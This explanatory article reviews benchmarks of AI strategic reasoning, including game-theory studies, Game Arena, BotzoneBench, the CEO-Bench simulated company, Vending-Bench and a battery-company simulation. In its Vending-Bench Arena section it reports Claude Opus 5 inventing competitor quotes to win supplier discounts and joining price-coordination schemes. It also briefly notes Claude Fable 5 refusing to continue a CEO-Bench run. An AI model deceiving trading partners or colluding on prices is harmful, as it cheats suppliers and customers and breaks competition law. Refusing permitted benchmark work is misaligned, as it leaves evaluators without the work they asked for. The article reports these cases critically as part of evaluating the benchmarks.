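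Jia and colleagues gave 22 models 13 small games as payoff tables, 30 times each. In their formula, they assume that every choice comes from some level of reasoning *k*. At level 0, the player chooses at random. At any higher level, the player expects a mix of lower-level opponents and works out the average payoff *U* of each action against them. The player then picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(γ*kU*), where γ measures how consistently the player acts on the calculation. Better actions are therefore more likely, especially at higher levels, but mistakes remain possible.

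The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so a share τ^*k* e^(−τ) / *k*! of choices comes from level *k*. Jia and colleagues find the values of τ and γ that make a model's 30 choices most probable, and report τ as its depth of reasoning. Without a separate γ, a player who thinks deeply but acts erratically could look like a shallow thinker.

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and China's DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced, were the strongest models overall, but none of them led in every game. In the basic competitive game, o1 had an estimated reasoning depth of 4.74, while DeepSeek-R1 had only 0.08. In the basic cooperation game, DeepSeek-R1 reached 3.55. Granite 3.1 MoE, which has just three billion parameters, had the greatest depth in the basic mixed-motive game. Longer chains of reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions. Including an invented identity in the instructions,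 such as a sex or a sexual orientation, changed the estimated depth of some models.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), compares models with people on one game. People ranked in the middle, and 17 of the model set-ups showed greater depth. Telling models to reason step by step had mixed results. Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but fell from 3.62 to 1.49 in a game about sending and reading signals.

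A low τ does not always mean shallow reasoning, however. Jia and colleagues' mixed-motive games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Some players recognize this, which takes only one step of reasoning, and cooperate anyway, but the formula can account for their choices only as shallow or random. In the basic mixed-motive game, o1 scored 0.14, which may reflect cooperation rather than shallow reasoning. The betting games in *GENSTRAT* avoid this ambiguity because the players have nothing to cooperate on.

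Depth of reasoning is also of limited use if it never changes. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model settles on one level at the start of a repeated game and stays there. If so, it would not learn from a rival who turned out to be more or less sophisticated than expected.

In mid-2025, models were clearly weak at understanding opponents. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on wargames, asked models to infer an opponent's character and predict the opponent's strategy. Even people of ordinary ability scored far higher than every model. DeepSeek-R1 did better at recognising an opponent's attitude to risk (55.8) than at predicting a strategy (42.2). Those models have since been superseded, and the *GENSTRAT* experiment with hidden programs provides more recent, though indirect, evidence. Leading models still win fewer chips than they could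 when they aren't told the opponent's strategy, but the same might be true of a person.

### Tournaments and fixed opponents

Kaggle's Game Arena is the best-known public tournament. Its September 2026 report covers models available that February. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess and 20,000 hands of two-player poker, in which every deal came up twice with the seats swapped. Unlike in *GENSTRAT*, the models kept a record of up to 100 hands and saw the opponent's cards after each one, so they could learn the opponent's habits. In Werewolf, an eight-player game, a few players are secretly werewolves and try to avoid discovery while everyone talks and votes.

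The models' ranking changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and in Werewolf, and it had already topped the Werewolf leaderboard of 22 January 2026 in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. It lost money in poker and came eighth of ten, while GPT-5.2 won. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that different games test different parts of strategic skill. This conclusion is in tension with the single ranking that held up so well in *GENSTRAT*, but the two are compatible if a common skill separates strong models from weak ones while the order among the strong models depends on the game.

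Rankings from such tournaments also depend on who takes part. Suppose model A wins 10 chips a round from model B. Both also play a weak model C, from which A wins 20 chips a round and B wins 100. B ranks first because it averages 45 chips a round and A averages only 15. If C withdraws, A ranks first, although neither A nor B plays any differently.

The choice of opponents also affected the poker results. Grok 4 came third on average winnings, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Large wins in favourable pairings raised its average, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player. The chess scale puts the weakest entrant at zero, so Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1325 is its lead over the last-placed model. Knockout events would be even less reliable, because each model meets only a few others. For this reason, the official ranking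 described in Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* uses matches between all pairs of models, and the exhibition tournament does not count towards it.

*BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the changing field of opponents with a fixed one. It takes conventional game-playing programs from Botzone, an online platform where such programs compete, and arranges them in levels. The program at level 0 makes random legal moves, and each further level usually beats the one below in 70% to 90% of matches. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decided games at a level. Its rating doesn't depend on which other models enter, and a new model has to play only the fixed programs.

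Fixed opponents also make progress easier to see. In *GTBench* (2024), models of the GPT-4 generation won almost no board-game matches against a search program. By early 2026, Li and colleagues found that the best models matched conventional programs of medium to high strength in several games. The two tests used different programs, so the comparison is rough.

Yet fixed opponents do not yield a ranking that holds everywhere. Four models took part in both BotzoneBench and Game Arena, and the two tests disagree sharply about their order:

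| Model | Chess, Game Arena rating | Chess, BotzoneBench level | Poker, Game Arena (big blinds won per 100 hands) | Poker, BotzoneBench level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 2 | +46.6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1 | −15.2 | 4 (held its own against the strongest programs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 1 | +12.8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | among the weaker models | 1 | −10.1 | 2 |

BotzoneBench gives a model the list of legal moves. Game Arena's chess harness does not, and a model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses the game. In poker, Game Arena instructs models to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit the opponent, while BotzoneBench gives no strategic advice. The opponents differ too. GPT-5.2's aggressive style won money from other language models but failed against the Botzone programs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had few strong poker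 programs, and that their chess programs are too far apart in strength to distinguish similar models. The published results cannot show which of these differences matters most, but they do show that calling a model "good at poker" means little without specifying the opponents and the instructions.

Time limits are another part of the set-up. Game Arena allows up to 60 minutes for one poker action. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) introduces STAR, a benchmark of one-on-one play that measures how efficiently and steadily a model acts as well as how often it wins. It reports a gap between abstract reasoning and effective action under time pressure. Li and colleagues, who allowed five minutes per decision, met the same problem and excluded a long-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B because it regularly ran out of time. Running out of time would be a serious fault in a bidding agent, but it matters much less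 for a decision about a ten-year lease.

### When nobody knows the rules

The main objection to games is that a firm seldom knows the rules, the players or the payoffs. A baker, for example, may not know what a price war with a supermarket would cost, or who else might open on the street. In *GENSTRAT*, a rulebook of up to 39,000 characters specifies these things before play begins. Even its market and negotiation games have payoffs set by a programmer. A model could therefore play all these games perfectly and still overlook an important competitor in a real market.

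The usual reply is that failure in a simple game is still informative, because a model that cannot find a good move when given the options and payoffs is unlikely to do better when it has to discover them first. This holds only if the model failed because of poor strategy. Claude Opus 4.5 came near the bottom in Game Arena's chess but made a profit in poker, so its chess result may reflect trouble keeping track of a board from written notation more than poor strategy.

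The reply is most convincing when the game is simple and the mistake is plain. In *GENSTRAT*'s negotiation, each model was given the value below which it would do better to make no deal. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted contracts worth less than that, and a model that makes this mistake when given the figure should not negotiate the baker's lease.

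## The view that only long-run results count, tested by running a simulated company

Chen and colleagues at Princeton argue that strategic skill cannot be shown by tests as short as a written case, which ends when the model submits its answer, or a betting game, which can end after a single deal. In most tests of AI agents, the goal is clear, the model acts briefly, and it soon gets feedback. A chief executive, by contrast, makes a long chain of decisions that affect one another, often with poor information, and a bad decision can look good for months.

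The baker, for example, could save money this month by switching to cheaper flour. Takings would hold up for a while, because few regulars leave after one disappointing loaf, so the switch would look like a success in a test that stopped after a month. Andon Labs, the firm behind the Vending-Bench tests, started from a related concern about whether a model keeps acting sensibly towards a goal over a long period, which it calls long-term coherence. Both teams built simulated businesses in which the score is the money left at the end.

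### How the simulated company works

NovaMind, the software company in *CEO-Bench*, starts with $1 million and no customers. If its cash falls below zero before the 500 days are over, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

The model can take any number of steps in each simulated week. It writes Python programs that call 34 tools and search a database of 19 tables. It uses these tools to set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, fund development, rent computing capacity, pay for support staff and market research, and negotiate with large customers.

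The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden standard of quality, which rises with the price. What matters to the customer is the surplus:

surplus = perceived quality − quality required at this price

A customer subscribes to the plan with the largest surplus, as long as it is positive and the price is within budget. If no plan qualifies on a billing day, the customer cancels. The simulator also keeps a satisfaction score for each customer, which it updates daily:

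satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × surplus today

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly customers change their minds. If λ were 0.9, a lasting one-point drop in surplus would lower satisfaction by only 0.1 on the first day, but by 0.65 after ten days. Satisfaction then affects the company's reputation, and reputation affects growth:

expected new prospects = reputation × room left in the market × demand conditions × (advertising + referrals)

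A model that cuts support therefore saves money at first but loses revenue later. Unsolved problems lower perceived quality, some customers cancel on their next billing day, and the company's reputation suffers, so each advertising dollar brings in fewer prospects.

From time to time, competitors also improve their products and customers come to expect more. The size of the jump is partly random, but it can be larger if NovaMind has made big general improvements, because competitors copy 20% to 50% of them. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Customers' tastes also drift, and the economy goes through cycles, about which the model receives only delayed figures.

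Chen and colleagues introduce their project with the story of how Steve Jobs cut Apple's range to four kinds of computer in 1997, when the company was close to bankruptcy. No model could make that decision at NovaMind, because the simulation represents the product as a single quality number. The designers left out ideas for changing a product because they found no reliable way to score them. They also left out fundraising, so a company that is growing fast but short of cash cannot look for an investor. The remaining decisions are mostly about pricing, budgeting and timing, which are a large part of running a company but don't include the kind of product decision Jobs made.

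### What the models earned

In the revised results of 22 July 2026, most models finished below the $1 million they started with, even in the best of their three runs. Claude Fable 5 came first with $12.63 million but went bankrupt in one run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only others to finish above $1 million. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol now have successors.

Fable 5's best run shows the late payoff that the designers wanted to test. Its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, a loss of roughly $12,500 a day, as it paid for advertising, development and computing capacity. Its cash then dropped sharply and recovered several more times before the investments paid off. Judging the strategy by its cash balance after a month would have meant abandoning it.

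The fixed set of rules that outdid every model, making $15.76 million, sells to a single customer group at fixed prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It rents enough computing capacity to cover recent use, and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research, never negotiates and ignores the social network.

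To find these settings, Chen and colleagues combined two price lists, two rules for choosing customers, three levels of spending and two cash limits, and kept the best of the 24 versions. All 24 ran in the same simulated market as the models, generated from the same random seed, so the winning settings are partly fitted to that market. The program also looked up the best advertising channel for its customer group in the simulator's own table and always used it, but the models had to work this out from sales records. In the first release, most of them put less than 20% of a group's advertising money into its best channel, which is the share that choosing randomly among the five channels would give.

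The comparison with the program is therefore unfair. A fairer one would choose the settings in some markets, test them in others, and make the program find the best channel by trial. Results for the other versions would also help, since a typical one may have made far less than the best.

Even if the program is not a fair opponent, its result shows that a company in this market can make more than $15 million by picking one group of customers and investing steadily in it. *CEO-Bench* is meant to measure, among other abilities, how well a model adapts to a changing world, but in the July results no model gained as much by adapting as the program did while hardly adapting at all.

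### What a company that did nothing would keep

A simpler baseline is missing from the published results: a company that does nothing. The simulator's formulas give most of the answer. With no advertising and no existing customers, the last bracket in the formula for new prospects is zero, so nobody ever subscribes. There is no usage to pay for, and development, support and research are optional. The only unavoidable cost is the daily charge for computing capacity, so the company would finish with:

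$1,000,000 − 500 × (daily cost of the cheapest capacity)

A company that does nothing for 500 days ends with $900,000 if the cheapest capacity costs $200 a day, and with nothing if it costs $2,000 a day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with $38,166, which is better than doing nothing only if that capacity costs more than about $1,920 a day. Survival is not clear evidence of skill either, because an idle company also survives at any charge below $2,000 a day.

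This matters most for the cautious models. In the first release, Claude Opus 4.7 survived all three runs and finished its best run with $389,959, having responded to setbacks mainly by cutting spending. A single run of an idle company would show whether the model managed a difficult company prudently or lost $600,000 that it could have kept by leaving the company alone.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, so the best model earned around 0.6% of that amount. They calculate $6.69 billion in revenue from all 26 groups, subtract about $2.16 billion in costs, and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for lost customers, slow negotiations and other friction. They describe the estimate as a rough guide to the room for improvement, not as an achievable plan.

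NovaMind could not afford to start the plan behind the $2.2 billion estimate. The plan begins all ten research projects on the first day, at a total cost of $9.2 million, when the company has $1 million. A company could adopt parts of the plan later as it grew, but the estimate does not account for the time that would take. Results well above $15.76 million are probably possible, but the estimate is a poor guide to how far above.

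### How the leaders lost their lead in a month

The same benchmark supported a different conclusion in June 2026. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup* reported that three models beat the fixed program in the first release.

| | Best run, June 2026 | Best run, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.78 million | above $1 million, below the fixed program |
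| GPT-5.5 | $21.30 million | $33,260 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported | $11.31 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $69,766 | $38,166 |
| Fixed program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

Chen and colleagues do not explain the change, but chance could account for some of it. GPT-5.5 had gone bankrupt in two of its three June runs, so its $21.3 million came from a single success. If its true chance of success was one in three, it would fail in all three new runs about 30% of the time ((2/3)³ ≈ 0.30). Opus 4.8 never went bankrupt in June, but it also finished above $1 million only once. Models that lead a noisy first round also tend to fall back in the second, because luck helped put them in front.

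Another problem with Fable 5's June result of $47.15 million is that Opus 4.8 produced an unknown share of it. According to a note that Chen and colleagues attached to the first release, one of Fable 5's three runs stopped when the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused.

The rules may have changed as well. Every plan has a usage quota, and customers think less of a plan whose quota is too small for them. In the main text of the revised paper, a small quota multiplies a customer's whole perception of quality by a factor, while in the appendix it subtracts a penalty. One explanation is that the designers changed the rule without updating the appendix.

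Such a change could have a large effect. Suppose a product has a quality of 10, a customer requires 6, and the quota covers only half of what the customer needs. If the penalty is 2 points, perceived quality is 8 and the customer stays. If the shortfall halves the whole score, perceived quality is 5 and the customer leaves. Computing makes up over 70% of costs in the designers' estimate for a company at full size, so under the first rule a company can save a great deal by giving customers less than they want. Under the second rule, the same policy can drive its customers away.

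The fixed program's identical score does not rule this out. Its quotas may have been generous enough that the change did not matter, or the designers may have carried over its June score without running it again. The published results do not show which explanation is right, and more than one may be.

A reader would conclude from the June table that the best models run a company better than a simple fixed program, and from the July table that they run it worse. Fable 5 came first both times, so the ranking was somewhat more stable than the measure of skill, but GPT-5.5 went from third place to losing nearly all its money. Results from a simulated company should be reported with a date and version, and the program should be rerun whenever the rules change. More runs would also help. The best June runs of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each cost a little over $200 in model fees, so ten runs of a leading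 model would cost about $2,000, a small sum compared with what a firm might stake on the results.

A claim that some model "leads CEO-Bench" may refer to a test in which it never ran a company, because several unrelated tests share the name. Weichsel (2026), at the AI firm Turing, introduced a CEO Bench with more than 500 finance and operations tasks, set in a fictional mattress-and-sleep brand with over 1,100 company files. Another CEO Bench gives ten models 151 executive scenarios. Its top score is 132.2, for OpenAI's o3, although its scores are described as percentages. Two other separate tests are *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, which has 13 scenarios about reallocating resources, and ERPBench, in which firms compete.

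### What makes the company hard to run

Chen and colleagues varied the simulator to find out where the difficulty comes from. These experiments use models from the first release, and The Decoder's June account already includes two of them, so the doubts about the June scores apply here too.

Models earned more when the team made competitors copy less of NovaMind's progress, and the task became much easier when there were no competitors. This supports the claim that a changing market is a large part of the challenge. It also means that whether models "can run a company" in this test depends on how aggressive the designers make the competitors, and nobody has matched that setting to a real software market.

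The results of a shorter simulation are harder to reconcile with the designers' argument. The designers cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the models to finish with as much cash as possible. If models fail because consequences arrive late, they should do much better when there is little time for late consequences, but only GPT-5.5 made a profit.

Fifty days may be too short for any investment to pay off, since Fable 5's best long run still showed a large loss after 30 days. But the models knew the deadline, so they could have spent almost nothing and kept most of their million, minus the charge for capacity. Models that spent heavily anyway made a mistake in simple planning, not in long-run strategy. The 500-day score therefore reflects both the ability to manage delayed consequences and the more basic ability to judge whether spending will pay off, and some models seem to lack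 the second.

The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex, because these products' standing instructions are written for software engineering. The models also acted less often there, but that may not be why they earned less. In the June results, models that took more steps did not generally do better. GLM 5.1 took 51.5 steps per simulated week, the most of any model in the table, and went bankrupt in all three runs, while Opus 4.8 took 10.8 and made $27.78 million. Claude Code and Codex may have lowered earnings in some other way, such as through how they handle memory over hundreds of days. The team had already rejected two open-source harnesses because of their memory handling.

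The researchers also looked for habits that separate good runs from bad ones. The two leading models in the original comparison, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, differed from the rest in four ways:

- They put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each customer group.
- Their forecasts of the company's cash four weeks ahead were more accurate during the first month.
- The word "competitor" appeared sooner in their notes after a competitor's first improvement.
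- They used the word "if" more often in their notes, which the researchers take as a sign of planning for different outcomes.

The first two are good measures, because they compare what a model did or predicted with a known truth. The other two are much weaker. A model can respond well to losing customers without ever writing "competitor", and a model that writes "if" a lot may just be wordy.

The spending records are more informative. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 put almost 90% of their development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors find harder to copy. The share was 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 43% for the remaining models. The fixed program puts over 95% of its development money into one group. Focusing on a few groups may explain much of the models' and the program's success in this market.

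The programs the models wrote also show analytical skill. On day 77, Opus 4.8 wrote a small simulation of its customer base to forecast cash under scenarios ranging from disastrous to optimistic. On day 133, GPT-5.5 searched its record of past negotiations to work out what large customers would pay. Few human founders would do either so thoroughly. In June, GPT-5.5 still went bankrupt in two out of three runs, so this skill did not ensure that the company survived.

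### Vending machines, rivals and promises

In Andon Labs's Vending-Bench 2, the model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for 365 simulated days. It has to find and negotiate with suppliers, restock, and deal with customers. In the comparison Chen and colleagues published in July, Claude Fable 5 finished with about $5,700 on average over five runs. That is more than eleven times what it started with, but about 9% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

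Chen and colleagues consider the vending business an easier test of long-run planning. Once a model has found good suppliers and products, it can repeat the same routine and its balance climbs fairly steadily. At NovaMind, it has to spend heavily for weeks before it knows whether the spending will pay off. The contrast is real, but it comes from comparing an average of five runs with the best of three, and an average looks smoother than a single run.

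Their more serious criticism is that a language model plays the supplier in Vending-Bench and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. The model being tested might promise to buy thousands of cans a month in return for a discount now. A real wholesaler would ask for a signed contract or a deposit, but the simulated supplier may simply agree. A high score could then reflect skill at persuading another language model.

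*CEO-Bench* avoids this by having large customers negotiate by formula. Each customer has a maximum price, which depends on its budget and on the product's quality, and its counter-offers move towards that maximum:

counter-offer in round *r* = maximum − γ^*r* × (maximum − first counter-offer)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the customer gives way. With a maximum of $100, a first counter-offer of $60 and γ = 0.5, the customer offers $60, then $80, then $90. After a set number of rounds it stops replying. Promises don't change these numbers, so a model cannot win by bluffing. However, the formula also doesn't reward honest persuasion or learning what a customer needs, which matter a great deal in real negotiations.

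In Vending-Bench Arena, models run rival businesses and respond to each other's actions, and the pursuit of profit there led to misconduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes Andon Labs's findings that Claude Opus 5 made up quotes from competitors to get better prices from suppliers, and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with its rivals. At one point the model identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing products between rivals or setting minimum prices. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

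Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. This count is hard to interpret because, if a truce was an agreement to keep prices up, making it was the offence and breaking it would have helped customers. The invented quotes are a clearer case of wrongdoing, since they are lies told to a trading partner for money.

Misconduct of this kind also affects what the score means. In a test that counts only money, a discount won with a false quote earns full credit, and nothing is deducted for the lawsuit, the fine or the supplier who refuses to deal with the firm again. Advocates of long-run tests say other benchmarks miss late costs like these. A simulated year in which nobody checks a quote or enforces the law misses them too, just as a one-month test of the baker's cheap flour would.

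## The view that general ability does not predict strategic judgement

Advocates of testing strategy with cases, games or simulated companies generally expect a model that gets better at science, programming and conversation to get better at strategy too. Allen and McDonald found an exception in their simulated battery company. Scores mostly rose with each generation of models until early 2025, but then GPT-5 and other leading models of that year scored below several smaller models and below the average business student.

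Some strategy scholars had already argued that the way language models learn makes them poor at the decisions that create the most value.

### Why learning from the past might not be enough

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, describe a language model as a system that learns from trillions of words which ones tend to occur together, and writes by predicting the next one. They argue that it cannot check a claim against the world, so it favours whatever its training text repeats most often. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Its answers would contradict Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun, because centuries of astronomy had put the Earth at the centre. They would be more likely to support the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer.

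People can act on a belief that the evidence does not yet support. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat it as a bias, but Felin and Holweg think new knowledge depends on it. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900, the scientist Joseph LeConte's data showed no flying bird heavier than 50 pounds, Lord Kelvin had declared flying machines impossible, and the pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died trying to fly. The Wright brothers studied why earlier attempts had failed and concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To work on lift, they built wind tunnels and measured how different wing shapes performed. They used their theory to decide which data to collect, and much of that data did not exist until they ran the tests.

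Felin and Holweg see valuable business strategy in the same way. If every firm can spot an opportunity in the same data, rivals will pursue it too. A firm gains more from a belief that others do not share, provided it also has a causal theory, which explains what would make the belief come true and how to test it. The baker might believe that nearby offices would pay for a weekly bread delivery. No sales record can confirm this, so the baker has to work out what would make the service succeed and try it with a few offices. If every baker asks the same language model instead, Felin and Holweg expect them to get much the same answer.

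The flight example shows that an unsupported belief can be right, but not how often such beliefs are right. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case that turned out well and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. They also limit their claim to the AI of their day and allow that later systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

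### The replies

In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a panel debate in the special issue of *Strategy Science*, Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan responds that people, too, learn only from past experience. He describes three ways to get new ideas from a model trained on old text. A system can generate and roughly evaluate millions of combinations of business model and market, much as a chess program searches through moves. Designers can assign roles to several copies of a model, so that one proposes a plan, another criticises it and a third plays the competitor. They can also combine language models with other kinds of predictive model. Csaszar adds that these methods need not resemble human thought.

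*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) lists the risk that models will give conventional advice among the main uncertainties about using them for strategy. Yet in the same research, experienced investors on average preferred business plans written by a language model to plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. This shows that a model can write a plan that investors like, but not that the business would have succeeded.

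Karim Lakhani of Harvard disputes the flight example. The Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research, and he argues that most innovation likewise recombines existing knowledge, which a model can do faster than any person. He also objects to comparing AI with a perfect causal reasoner, because real experts make many mistakes. Experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities in a German study from his laboratory. In his experience, executives rarely use formal causal logic.

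Felin replies with two pieces of evidence. The first comes from Ranke-4B, a set of models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on text from before a cut-off date, such as 1913, which allows a real version of the 1633 thought experiment. Felin reports that these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time. But most people in 1913 did too, so the result is weak evidence without a human comparison. The second, more relevant to business, is a 2025 study by Bonelli. It found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and predictive analytics shifted their money towards start-ups resembling past successes, and became less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare major successes. The study is evidence that predictions from past data can steer investors away from novelty, though it did not test how a language model would choose.

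The original argument that models can only restate what people have written no longer holds for problems with a checkable answer. Felin and Holweg describe a model that learns only by predicting text, but the sociologist James Evans notes in the same debate that newer reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, in which training rewards correct answers. On these problems, the model is rewarded for being right even if most of its training text is wrong.

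The objection is harder to dismiss in strategy, where a decision may take years to prove right or wrong and nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out, so there is little feedback for training models. Csaszar accepts this, but thinks AI can do strategy provided that scholars find ways to score strategic decisions so that models can learn from the results. He and Felin therefore disagree less than their essay titles suggest, since both think that current models lack something they would need to learn strategy well.

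### Which parts of the dispute a benchmark can test

Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), who wrote the introduction to the special issue, divide strategic reasoning into four levels:

1. Forecasting what will happen if a trend continues, such as how many staff a firm will need next year.
2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as spending more on marketing.
3. Working out what would happen if the firm did something it has never done. Apple did this when it reasoned from its success with phone chips that it should design chips for its laptops.
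4. Building a new causal model of a business that does not exist yet, as Sam Walton did with Walmart.

They leave open whether AI has to reason causally to do well at the higher levels, or could get there through search and prediction.

A simulation can test the first three levels, because its designer knows what each available action will lead to. It can show whether a model invests in something before the sales figures support it, a behaviour Felin and Holweg think models lack. It mostly cannot test the fourth level, because it contains only the options its designer thought of. A score also cannot show whether the model reasoned causally or reached a good decision in another way.

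### Eight years at a battery company

In Back Bay Battery, the player manages a battery maker for up to eight simulated years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established product, the absorbed glass mat battery, and 20% from supercapacitors, an emerging technology. Each year, the player sets a sales forecast and a price for each technology and divides a research budget among five kinds of improvement in each, which makes 14 numbers in total. Allen and McDonald's software gave the model all the available information as text and entered its numbers into the simulation, so the model did not need to search for data or write programs, which *CEO-Bench* requires.

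Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and no player can avoid the decline entirely. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated research before demand responds, but demand can grow very fast after a breakthrough. The best results usually come from making the old battery cheaper to produce while making small, early investments in the new one. Players who ignore supercapacitors can earn good profits but end up with a weaker company, and those who invest too quickly can run out of money for the research.

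In the standard "advanced" mode, the player can also be dismissed if unit sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the division loses money three years in a row. Players still have a reason to forecast too high, because the research budget cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue. A player who forecasts $300 million instead of $200 million can spend $9 million on research instead of $6 million. But if sales then come to $200 million at the planned prices, unit sales are a third below forecast, and the player will be dismissed if that continues for more than three years.

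To prevent recall, Allen and McDonald renamed the old battery the "AeroBond Matrix" and the supercapacitor the "Quantum Storage Cell". They also reworded the opening briefing. The invented names hide useful knowledge as well, because someone who has read about supercapacitors can guess at their prospects but has no such basis for judging a Quantum Storage Cell. That name may also sound like hype, which could make a cautious model less likely to favour the technology. Every model saw the same names, but the models may have reacted to them differently. Repeating the test with several sets of names would show whether the choice of names affects the results.

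### What happened in 2025

Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models, most of them in August 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers added in December. The open models generally scored much lower than the proprietary ones and showed little sign of improvement over time.

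GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned high profits from the old battery and very little from the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". These models also tended to lose their jobs earlier, which lowered their total revenue because they sold nothing in the remaining years. But their revenue was low compared with their profit even when they kept their jobs.

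The researchers then compared the results with two general tests, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) and LMArena's chat ratings. Models with higher science scores did better at the battery company from GPT-3.5 to o4-mini, but worse from o3-mini to GPT-5. The link with chat ratings also levelled off or reversed. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers may be tuning models for programming, chat and science in ways that make them worse at handling uncertainty.

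Release date alone does not explain the pattern. The version names of o3 and o4-mini carry the same date, 16 April 2025, yet o4-mini came second and o3 fell below the students. Claude Sonnet 4, in third place, is a month newer than o3. Among OpenAI's reasoning models from the first half of 2025, the small ones beat the large one, so the cause may have more to do with size or training method than with release date. The reversal also covers only a few models, and anyone who looks for a turning point after seeing the results is likely to find one.

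The finding describes models from 2025, all of which now have successors. The project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, notes a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art models", but no re-run with models from 2026 appears to be public. *CEO-Bench* gives some reason to doubt that the finding still holds, because the three models that finished with more than their starting money in July 2026 were also among the strongest general models of the time.

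### Poor judgement or a different goal

The prompt gave the models no goal beyond making "the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year", and the students had no stated goal either. A model that protected current profit may therefore have been pursuing a goal that gets too little weight in the scoring.

Allen and McDonald measured three outcomes: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from the new technology in the final year. To avoid counting the same money twice, they left that last amount out of total revenue. They put each outcome on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best:

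normalised result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

The composite score is the plain average of the three. Suppose one player protects the old business and another balances the two:

| | Profit | Revenue | New-technology revenue | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% on profit, 10% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects current profit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
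| Balances old and new | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The balanced player wins under equal weights but loses when profit counts for 80%. The order changes once profit counts for more than about 57%, if the other two measures share the rest equally.

Equal weights also favour growth more than they seem to, because two of the three measures tend to rise together. Across the models' results, new-technology revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit. If all three measures vary by the same amount, these figures imply that the composite has a correlation of 0.93 with total revenue and 0.70 with profit.

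The scale depends on extreme runs. If the lowest new-technology revenue is zero and the highest is $200 million, a run with $100 million scores 0.5. A single run with $500 million would cut that score to 0.2. Allen and McDonald warn that the composite is sensitive to its weights and advise readers to look at the three measures alongside it.

There is a good argument for giving weight to growth, however. A company that has spent eight years taking profit from a declining product is worth less at the end than one with a growing new business, and total profit does not show the difference. A better score would add total profit to an estimate of the company's value in the final year. The composite rewards something similar, but nobody has shown that its three parts should count equally.

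Allen and McDonald ran two checks that help to separate ability from choice of goal. In one, the prompt told models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than before. Models such as o3-mini did much worse, because they spent so heavily on the new technology that the simulation dismissed them early. Scores were lower on average, but newer models now generally scored higher than older ones, which weakens the claim that general progress had stopped helping.

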